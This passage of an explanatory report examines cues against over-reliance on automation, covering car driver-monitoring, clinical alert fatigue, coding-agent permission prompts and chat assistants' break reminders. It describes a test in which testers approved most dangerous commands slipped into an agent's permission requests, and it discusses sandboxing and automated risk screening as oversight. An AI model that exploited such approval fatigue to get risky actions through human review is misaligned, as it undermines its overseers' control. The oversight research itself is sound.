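At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 1,000 feet in ten seconds. The Autopilot version in the Tesla study was slower than this standard. When its alerts escalated, the first stage had been a silent message lasting 13 seconds on average, which a driver looking down at a phone could easily miss.

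IIHS engineers tested 14 systems from nine manufacturers. They covered the monitoring camera, obscured the driver's face, looked down, and held a foam block the size of a phone. One system earned an acceptable rating overall, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The ratings for individual features, listed in IIHS's *partial automation safeguards*, show where the problems were:

| Feature | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
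|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention alerts | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Driver monitoring was weaker than alerts or emergency procedures. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, did well on the other two but monitored drivers poorly, so it could fail to detect that a driver needed an alert.

The ratings table was unchanged in January 2026, although it covers cars from 2021 to 2024 and manufacturers have updated their software since. The two Tesla systems, for instance, ran software versions from before the company's December 2023 recall.

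The ratings put only limited pressure on manufacturers. The 2026 criteria in IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) cover crash tests, headlights and crash prevention, so a car can win the top award even if its attention alerts are poor. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Consumer Reports announced before the IIHS ratings appeared that it would give points for partial automation only if the driver monitoring was adequate.

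Regulators have made uneven progress. Since July 2024, the European Union has required new types of car to have a system that warns distracted drivers, whether or not any automation is on. In the United States, Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the road-safety regulator's guidance on how driver-assistance systems should communicate was almost a decade out of date. The regulator was still collecting data on how well the systems' safeguards work.

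There is little evidence so far that partial automation makes driving safer, even with alerts. IIHS found that partial automation in the BMW and Nissan vehicles it studied added no benefit beyond crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. In June 2026 one of its senior vice-presidents still saw no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring, according to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*. These comparisons cover the automation as a whole, so they can't show how many crashes the alerts prevented.

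### Inattention is not the same as over-reliance

A driver can be inattentive without trusting the car too much. People also check their phones when they are doing all the driving themselves, and Mueller and colleagues mention habit and boredom as reasons. Someone who glances at a message may know that the car can't drive itself.

A driver can also rely too much on the car while keeping both hands on the wheel and both eyes on the road. They may brake too late for a stopped lorry because they expected the car to brake. Neither a steering sensor nor a camera would detect this over-reliance.

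Surveys suggest that mistaken beliefs about the technology are common. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports on a survey of 600 people, in which 53% of regular Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. About 40% of the Super Cruise and Autopilot users had experienced a lockout, in which the system switches off and won't restart, according to Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022). The two systems with lockouts therefore had the users who were most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. The systems also differ in how well they drive and how companies advertise them, so this doesn't show that lockouts cause over-trust, but it does suggest that strict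 alerts don't necessarily correct what people believe.

The Volvo study offers a better way to separate the two problems because it compared the same drivers with the automation on and off. Distraction that occurs in both conditions is probably habit. Extra distraction with the automation on is a sign that drivers are relying on the car to watch the road.

### Which lessons carry over?

Over-reliance is easier to detect in a car because a Level 2 driver must always supervise. The car can treat any long lapse as a mistake without estimating whether the driver or the automation would do better. The drone's detection rule needed that estimate for every choice, and a writing assistant would need it too, since nobody has to check every sentence a chatbot produces. The alerts in these cars also address only over-reliance, and never encourage a driver who supervises well but is too nervous to use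 the automation.

Physical danger also justifies interruptions that people would not tolerate elsewhere. Few would accept an alert every three minutes while drafting a letter. In a car, a needless alert only requires the driver to nudge the wheel, while a missed lapse in attention can kill someone.

Users of AI assistants, like drivers, will probably learn whatever action makes a cue go away. If an assistant asks them to tick a box saying they have checked an answer, they may learn to tick it without checking, just as drivers learned to nudge the wheel. A better design would make the action part of the check, for instance by asking users to pick out the passage in a source that supports the claim. People may still find a shortcut, so designers would need to look at what users do after the cue as well as how quickly they respond to it.

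In the Tesla study, counting only escalated alerts would have given a misleading picture of steady improvement, and stopping after the first week would have missed most of the change. Experiments on reliance cues for doctors or chatbot users would therefore need to run for weeks and measure whether people still check the AI's work between cues.

Lockouts may be less useful outside cars, because someone whose chatbot stops answering can open another one in seconds, while a driver can't switch to a different autopilot mid-journey.

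Research on cars also suggests that the design of the shared task matters as well as the alerts. Some systems switch off when the driver steers, while others let the driver make small corrections. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers who were used to the second kind were more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. The drivers may have differed in other ways, so the design may not have caused the difference. The nearest equivalent for a writing assistant might be a draft that people can correct line by line without starting again, which would keep them involved before any cue is necessary.

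## How can cues make things worse?

Cues do harm when they interrupt other work or discourage people from taking good advice, and when people stop reading them or obey them without thinking. Systems that monitor users closely enough to time a cue also raise objections about surveillance and manipulation. Some drivers quickly learned to get around a cue by nudging the steering wheel, but the longest record of people ignoring alerts comes from medicine.

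### Alerts that doctors override

When a doctor prescribes a drug, clinical decision support software checks it against the patient's other drugs and known allergies. If the software finds a conflict, it shows an alert, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. Doctors usually override it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49% to 96%. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions.

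Many alerts need no action, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors have stopped paying attention. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven medically warranted action before the next regular visit, and cites research in which up to 84% of overrides were appropriate. Still, in a survey reported in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of physicians found alerts helpful, but 55% admitted dismissing them unread.

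Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. People may get more alerts than they have time to sort through (overload), or they may respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it (desensitisation). The remedy for overload is to show fewer alerts, and for desensitisation it is to retire old alerts or change how they look.

The data came from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a vaccine was due) and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians with more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Acceptance of six newly introduced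 reminders did not decline over time, so the results favour overload over desensitisation as the explanation. But desensitisation may occur with other alerts. In a study cited by Ancker and colleagues, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

If extra reminders really cause the 30% drop, adding more can reduce both the share and the number of reminders that clinicians accept. The typical clinician in the study got about three reminders per visit and accepted about 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, acceptance would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit. With five, it would fall to about 10%, or 0.49 per visit.

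The study compared clinicians who may have differed in other ways, which could have affected the results. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation well.

### Does cutting alerts help?

In January 2014 a hospital in Baltimore stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after. The last three rows of the table cover orders that triggered a single alert.

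| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered an alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Acceptance, all alerts | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Acceptance, interaction alerts | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Acceptance, duplicate-drug alerts | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Acceptance, allergy alerts | 21.4% | 17.9% |

The hospital had hoped that staff would pay more attention to the alerts that remained, but acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts didn't change and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. Acceptance of interaction alerts rose, but staff may not have changed their behavior. They may have already been accepting 3.9% of severe alerts, with milder alerts lowering the earlier average. The researchers couldn't separate the two kinds in the earlier data.

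The cut did spare staff many interruptions. By my simplest calculation, about 22,600 fewer orders triggered an alert, and staff cancelled perhaps 400 fewer orders in response to alerts.

The trade was worthwhile if the milder alerts seldom mattered, but the study did not measure harm to patients. At the hospital described in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what doctors prescribed, which suggests that those alerts had been taking up attention with little benefit.

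Ranking alerts by severity looks more promising. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals that both checked for drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital whose system ranked them, compared with 34% at the other. The first system would also produce a rate of exactly 100% if it refused to place the order, so the figure may be weak evidence about attention. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, notes that ranked alerts and software that learns which alerts to suppress have been feasible in single-site studies.

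Removing repeated cues may be the easiest improvement. In Ancker and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the typical clinician's reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats. A chatbot that warned about invented references could warn the user once, and not again unless the user started to rely on a different kind of claim.

### Crying wolf

People may ignore alerts because there are too many of them. They may also ignore them because most turn out to be false, which is called the "cry wolf" effect. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones that could prevent harm.

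Ignoring alerts can be sensible when few of them need action. If one alert in eleven does and each takes 30 seconds to check, a doctor spends five and a half minutes to find each useful one. That is worthwhile if the useful alert prevents a dangerous bleed, but few people would spend as long to catch a clumsy sentence in an email.

Alarms on hospital wards show how warnings can make things worse. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, covers 48 studies of alerting, of which 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Staff who faced many false alarms began to ignore alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient's decline, and sometimes switched them off on purpose.

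Reliance cues are especially prone to this effect. When over-reliance is rare, even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms, as in the earlier example. Users may also dismiss a justified cue as a false alarm if the answer they check happens to be correct.

Early mistakes may do the most harm. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) describes a simulated operations centre where participants sorted security alerts with an AI's help. Participants who saw misleading recommendations early on kept checking and overriding the AI after it had improved. A cue system that starts with a run of false alarms could lose its users' trust in the same way, which is a reason to start with a strict threshold for showing cues and relax it later.

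The better remedy is to make the alarms more accurate, which can be routine work. At the teaching hospital with the 88.2% override rate, the software produced false alerts because it searched too wide a period for conflicting drugs and didn't account for patient data such as heart-rhythm measurements. One combination of blood thinners triggered half of the very severe alerts, so improving one rule could make a noticeable difference.

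### The cost of an interruption

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system in which alerts interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of their time. That is less than five seconds per alert, but it doesn't include the time staff then need to find their place again.

Even a very short interruption can make people lose their place in a task. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), people did a task with a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they went to the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it.

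Interruptions do less harm when they come between tasks, at least in the laboratory. In *On the Need for Attention-Aware Systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006), people interrupted in the middle of a task took 3% to 27% longer and made about twice as many errors as people interrupted between tasks.

Outside the laboratory, software can interrupt people at moments that only look like breaks. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record. One explained that they open a chart "with a very specific goal", so an alert at that point interrupts a task they have already begun mentally, even if they haven't started anything in the record yet.

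People tend to miss messages placed at the side of the screen to avoid interrupting them, as they did with the drone's gauge. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that didn't. Letting clinicians postpone an alert saved no time, partly because the alert came back.

A reliance cue also has to appear before the person acts on the AI's answer. For an email, the last useful moment is just before the user presses "Send". For a long report, a writing assistant could collect doubtful claims and show them together when the writer finishes a section.

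Some AI coding agents, which write software and run commands for a developer, now interrupt their work to ask what the developer wants. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about when they would like this to happen. About 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when their instructions were ambiguous. Developers tended to want check-ins for problems they had already had with agents. Of those who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted it to pause when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. The survey covered only preferences, so it can't show whether such pauses lead to better code.

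### Approving whatever an agent asks

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. These requests are a kind of reliance cue, because they make the developer decide whether to trust the agent with each action. But they appear for harmless and dangerous actions alike, dozens or hundreds of times a day.

Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, a coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be reasonable, since most commands are safe. To test whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

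Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain that decline, but not why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and others may have cared less because mistakes in the test environment couldn't damage their own files.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often did this for at least one type of action. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, compared with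 43% among those who hadn't. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could matter because heavy users may be more likely both to hear of problems and to stop reading requests.

Agents' permission requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking permission. In 31, the request gave too little information, for instance by showing a short command that runs a script but not what the script would do. Reading such a request more slowly would not help much.

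*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. An adaptive system that learned from a tired user's approvals could ask for approval less often just when the user is least likely to notice a problem.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several remedies:

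- **Always allow:** the user approves a type of action once and never sees the request again. This removes the interruptions but lets more actions through unchecked.
- **Sandbox:** the agent works freely inside a sealed-off area and asks only when it needs to leave. Anthropic reported 84% fewer requests with this method, but it is only as safe as the boundary.
- **Plan approval:** the user approves a whole plan in place of each step.
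- **Risk screening:** software judges each action and involves the user only when the risk is high.

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. But plans also give people more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully.

In May 2026, the comparison described risk screening as not yet adopted in any company's product. In August, Anthropic made something close to it the default for many Claude Code users. An automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It missed 116, of which the human testers had caught only 6.

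Anthropic ran this experiment on its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that work for longer without stopping. But the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss. When a cue requires a judgement that people rarely make well, automating the routine cases may protect them better than adding another prompt.

### An instruction to stay sceptical

A cue can also make people more doubtful and still leave them worse off. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, looked for this effect in four experiments with 131 people at Paderborn University. Participants first sorted 216 images without help. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others sorted pictures into real and AI-generated ones. In a second session, they sorted images with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive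 blocks, and then 90% again.

Before the second session, all participants read that the AI was very good at the task but could make mistakes. One group also read that human intuition was useful for spotting those mistakes, and that its members should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. The table shows how each group's sensitivity (d′) changed from the first session to the second, and how often its answers matched the advice.

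| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Change in d′, all advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| Change in d′, correct advice | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Change in d′, wrong advice | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| Followed correct advice | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Followed wrong advice | 46.0% | 44.2% |

Peters and Scharlau's results support a weaker claim than the one in their abstract, which says that the instruction worsened performance. The overall difference was tiny, and the only clear effect was that the sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice. That group may also have lost slightly less from wrong advice, but this difference could be due to chance. In one of the four experiments, the sceptical group did better overall.

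The instruction probably caused problems because it applied equally to every piece of advice. Like the blanket distrust in the example of a hundred disagreements, it didn't help people find the wrong answers. Rejecting good advice also hurt performance considerably in this task, because people did far better with the AI (an average d′ of 1.83) than without it (0.95).

The instruction also appeared only once, before a long series of images, so people may have stopped thinking about it. Peters and Scharlau mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance. People may also remain sceptical of an AI but stop acting on that scepticism. After the period when the AI performed badly, participants in both groups reported less trust than before, but their performance with its advice returned to the earlier level.

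Designers can reduce overcorrection by tying each cue to a specific doubt about one answer, and by also giving cues when people ignore advice they should take.

### When silence looks like approval

When a system warns about some answers, users may assume that the others are safe to rely on. A warning system that catches only some errors can therefore leave people worse off than having no warnings.

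Suppose an AI makes 20 mistakes in 100 answers, and a person checking its work without cues catches 10 of them. A new system flags 12 of the 20 mistakes, and the person, now alert, catches 9 of those 12.

| What the person does with unflagged answers | Caught with a flag | Caught without a flag | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks them as carefully as before | 9 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 13 |
| Stops checking them | 9 of 12 | 0 of 8 | 9 |

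The flags help if the person keeps checking the unflagged work too, but do harm if the person stops checking it. Looking only at the flagged work would hide this harm, because the person catches three-quarters of the flagged mistakes in both rows.

There is little direct evidence that people read silence this way, but they do rely on a system's signals of certainty. Malamas and Koutras found that participants were more likely to accept recommendations in assertive language, even when the underlying alerts were of the same quality. A run of high-confidence recommendations also moved people more quickly towards accepting every recommendation. In the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier, people followed confidence labels that were almost useless.

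Useful alerts may encourage this kind of dependence more than useless ones. One clinician in the hospital interviews said that staff felt no fatigue from their system's alerts because they didn't rely on them. Another comment was that a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back would be welcome, since doctors spend so much time keeping track of them. Such an alert would save effort by letting doctors stop keeping track, so a missed alert could go unnoticed for longer.

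People can also act on a correct alert without any benefit. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues tested alerts about a sudden loss of kidney function in a randomised trial at six hospitals. Physician's Weekly reports that the alerts led to slight changes in care among more than 6,000 patients, such as extra urine tests, but did not reduce deaths or the need for dialysis. At two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of the patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the others. This result needs confirmation because it comes from only two of the six hospitals, and other trials are less worrying. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. They found that alerts were linked to a lower risk of the injury getting worse, but not to lower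 mortality.

A system can make the absence of a warning less misleading by labelling unflagged answers as either "checked, no problem found" or "not checked". It could also state how many errors it usually misses. Neither measure will work if people stop reading the labels. To test for this, an organisation could occasionally plant a harmless error in an unflagged answer, as in the reliance drills described earlier, and see whether anyone notices.

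### Watching people in order to help them

To detect misplaced reliance, a system has to record how people work. The methods described so far track what people type, copy and accept, where they look, and, in some experiments, their brain activity. A manager could use the same records to see which employees approve everything the AI suggests.

A worker might reasonably object to being scored on how they rely on AI, even if the aim is safety. The scores are often wrong, and they can make a problem with the job, such as too little time, look like the worker's fault. Once workers know that their employer is measuring their checking, they may click through sources just to have it recorded.

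Surveillance could also lead people to hide the problem it is supposed to reveal. In a survey that removed identifying details from their answers, developers told Wu and colleagues about approving actions without close review. They might be less frank with an employer who could hold their answers against them.

Designers can answer part of this objection by limiting where the data goes. A cue needs an estimate only for the next few minutes, so the system could make it on the user's device and delete it after the session. Managers could see team totals without individual scores, which would be enough to show that a tool produces too many requests. These limits are less practical when the system has to learn about each person over weeks, because it then needs a lasting profile.

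Letting people switch off cues respects their judgement, but the people who most need cues may be the first to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. One compromise is to let users choose the form and frequency of ordinary cues while keeping a few compulsory stops for actions that are hard to undo.

### Raising trust that the AI hasn't earned

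If a system can detect when someone doubts an AI, its developer can use the same techniques to correct under-reliance or simply to promote the AI. Supporting reasons like Srinivasan and Thomason's could be given for wrong answers as well as right ones. Their false "thinking" message had little effect, but a company with millions of users could keep testing messages until one worked.

Assertive wording already has this effect, judging by Malamas and Koutras's results, and it is easy to add. A company that earns more when people use its AI more has a reason to measure success by how often they accept the AI's suggestions. Users would have trouble noticing, because a reassuring message looks the same whether or not it is justified.

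Telling users that a cue appeared because the system classified them as too sceptical lets them discount it, but doesn't show whether the cue is right. An outside evaluator could test that by comparing how the cue changes acceptance of correct and wrong answers. If acceptance rises from 60% to 75% for correct answers and from 30% to 45% for wrong ones, the cue has made people more compliant but no better at telling the two apart.

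A cue that shows evidence gives users some protection because they can check it themselves. Instead of "This answer is reliable", the system could show the passage that supports a claim, the result of a test, or the exact lines that an agent wants to change. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secret files without close review, although they may be more careful people. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be reversed. A company could still mislead users by showing only evidence in the AI's favour, so a reassuring cue should also include the best reason for doubt, if there is one.

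## Do today's chat assistants alert people who rely on them too much?

Today's chat assistants mostly do not alert people who rely on them too much. ChatGPT and Claude can remind people to take a break, and OpenAI trains its models to respond differently when someone seems emotionally attached to them. But as of early December 2026, neither appears to have a feature that detects when a person is accepting its answers too readily and warns them. CRiDiT, the chatbot that tried to do this, is a research prototype.

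### What the assistants show, and when

The most common measure is a line near the text box warning that the assistant can make mistakes. The line is always shown, and its wording is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

Break reminders run on a timer. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced a pop-up for long sessions that tells people they have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. People can continue the chat or click a button that reads "This was helpful".

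Claude's users can set a reminder to appear every 15, 30 or 45 minutes, or every few hours, according to Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard*. They can also set quiet hours for times when they would prefer not to use Claude. Anthropic describes both as boundaries that users choose for themselves, and anyone who reaches one can press "Continue".

Claude's usage recap, Reflect, comes closest to asking people about their reliance. Anthropic launched it as a beta in July 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic's Reflection*, 2026) and took it out of beta on 24 November (Jalloh, *Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini All Shipped New Features Nobody Announced*, 2026). It summarises up to 12 months of use by topic and type of task. It also asks users questions, such as what they want to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster (MacRumors, *Anthropic Adds 'Reflect' Feature to Claude for Tracking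 Your Usage*, 2026).

That is a good question for someone who is relying on the AI too much, but they have to look for it. Anthropic generates the recap only when a user with memory switched on opens the Reflect page in the settings.

Study modes, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all introduced in 2025, also depend on the user. In these modes, the assistant gives hints and asks questions before it gives a full answer. But students have to switch the mode on, so it mainly reaches people who already want to do more of the work.

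Two OpenAI measures respond to what a person writes. In October 2025, the company changed ChatGPT's default model partly to address "emotional reliance", which Search Engine Journal describes as signs of an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. The other measure, Trusted Contact, applies when a conversation suggests a serious risk of self-harm. Trained OpenAI staff review the conversation, and ChatGPT may then notify someone the user chose in advance.

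| Measure | What triggers it | Adaptive to misplaced reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Nothing, since everyone sees it | No |
| ChatGPT's break reminder | A long session | No |
| Claude's break reminders and quiet hours | Times the user has set | No |
| Study modes | The user switches them on | No |
| Claude's Reflect | The user opens the page | No |
| ChatGPT's response to emotional reliance | Signs of unhealthy attachment | Partly, but not to acceptance of wrong answers |
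| Trusted Contact | Signs of self-harm, after human review | No, it responds to a different risk |

OpenAI reported that the October 2025 model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. These figures come from internal tests and clinicians' reviews of the model's responses. They don't measure whether users became less attached to ChatGPT.

Trusted Contact shows that a company can use the content of a chat to trigger an alert. But the same approach would be hard to apply to over-reliance, because staff could not review every conversation in which someone might be accepting a wrong answer.

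### Long sessions and wrong answers

Most of these measures address overdependence more than over-reliance, though either can occur without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues describe over-reliance as a failure of judgement in a particular instance, and overdependence as a pattern of letting an AI replace one's own judgement and learning.

A break reminder would miss a lawyer who over-relies on a chatbot by pasting one invented court case into a filing after perhaps two minutes of use. It might reach someone who asks a chatbot to plan every meal, and who may be dependent on it even if the recipes are excellent. It would also interrupt a researcher who had spent three hours checking the chatbot's claims against the original papers.

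Session length is therefore a poor signal of over-reliance. It may be more useful for helping people who want to spend less time with a chatbot, which is the purpose OpenAI gives for its reminders.

### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave in the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant should help users deal with the wider world on their own and not make decisions for them. In one example, a user who feels misunderstood asks whether to stop talking to all their friends. The assistant should sympathise, point out that cutting everyone off might leave them lonelier, and suggest talking to someone they trust, without encouraging them to turn to the chatbot.

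OpenAI wants ChatGPT to withhold its verdict on big personal decisions. If a user asks whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT should help them think about what has changed. This resembles the forced-thinking designs tested in experiments, but the topic of the question triggers this response, whether or not the user tends to follow the AI's advice.

The Model Spec also lets the assistant push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, as long as it respects the user's final decision. Under these instructions, the assistant can comment on a user's reliance when it judges that a comment is worthwhile.

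Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can provide it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

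This test fits the Othello experiment described earlier, where asking for the solution made more sense for someone who wanted to win than for someone who wanted to learn.

The test is less useful for catching wrong answers. On reflection, nobody would endorse accepting a false claim, but Claude can't apply the test unless it suspects the claim is false.

On the other hand, Askell and Carlsmith also don't want Claude to add needless warnings, lecture people, or be condescending about their ability to make informed decisions. A model trained on both instructions has to weigh the risk of staying silent against the risk of nagging, often with little information about the user.

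The models don't always behave as these two documents describe. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in public use don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude.

### The Penn State test of verification buttons

Liao and Sundar's experiment tested several cues that a chatbot company could add fairly easily. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the study for Penn State, where Sundar works. The researchers told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

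The chatbot was either highly conversational or less so. Participants also saw one of four designs:

- **No check:** the answer appeared without a way to verify it.
- **Warning icon:** a small icon warned that the information might be wrong.
- **Optional check:** a button let people see whether evidence supported the answer.
- **Required check:** people had to press the button before going on.

People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The warning icon did not significantly change this. Trust fell only among people who pressed a verification button, who were also less likely to accept the false claims. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants checked.

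The experiment recorded whether people accepted the claims, as well as their attitudes. But it seems to have given everyone only false information, so we can't tell whether people judged the claims better or just distrusted all of them.

The people who chose to check may also have been more sceptical to begin with. The required check avoids that problem if the researchers compare everyone assigned to it with everyone assigned to no check. McVerry reports the direction of the results but not their size, and treats everyone who pressed a button as one group.

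A real assistant would also have to find the evidence itself, whereas the experiment supplied it. Google tried this in 2023 with a button in its chatbot, then called Bard. The button compared statements in an answer with search results and highlighted the statements that the results seemed to support or contradict. Such a check can fail when the search results are wrong too.

Requiring the check catches more errors but takes more effort. Suppose an assistant gets 5 of 100 answers wrong and checking a wrong answer reveals the error 80% of the time. If people check all 100 answers, they catch 4 errors, or one for every 25 checks. If they check a random half, they catch 2 errors on average, which is still one for every 25 checks. An optional button therefore reduces the effort per error caught only if people use it on the more doubtful answers. Pressing a compulsory button may also become a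 reflex, as nudging the steering wheel can for drivers.

### Do disclaimers work any better elsewhere?

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews measures of which general warnings have the weakest and most mixed record. In one experiment, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they took its advice on diagnoses. ChatGPT's users see nearly the same wording every day. The main exception to this weak record is the fixed disclaimer in the LSAT study described earlier.

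Blanchard and colleagues also describe an intervention, focused on sources, that made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. A company that added such a feature and then surveyed its users might wrongly conclude that the feature had worked.

More specific information seems to help more. In another experiment in the review, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people spot its errors and rely on it appropriately in three kinds of task. The experiment measured people's behaviour as well as their opinions. A chatbot could similarly warn people about page numbers and quotations, for example, if it got those wrong most often.

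The review also covers a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which the AI expressed doubt in the first person. They gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a simulated AI search engine. When the AI began some answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. This is some of the better evidence for having the assistant itself warn people, because they became more accurate as well as more cautious. However, the AI commented on its own answers, not on the user's habits.

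No published trial appears to have tested whether break reminders reduce over-reliance, or evaluated a commercial assistant that tells people they seem to be relying on it too much.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers over-reliance on high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Companies that provide these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output. The article doesn't require a real-time cue, so a company might try to comply through training, instructions or screen design.

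The Act, passed in 2024, originally set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whatever the start date, Article 14 would not cover someone using a chatbot to draft a letter, though it could cover an employer that used the same underlying model to rank job applicants.

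The disclosure rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act apply to ordinary chatbots. They require companies to let people know that they are dealing with an AI and to make AI-generated content identifiable. Someone who knows that an answer came from an AI can still believe it when it is false.

Two US states were early to require periodic reminders. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that run AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a company that knows a user of its companion chatbot is a minor must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

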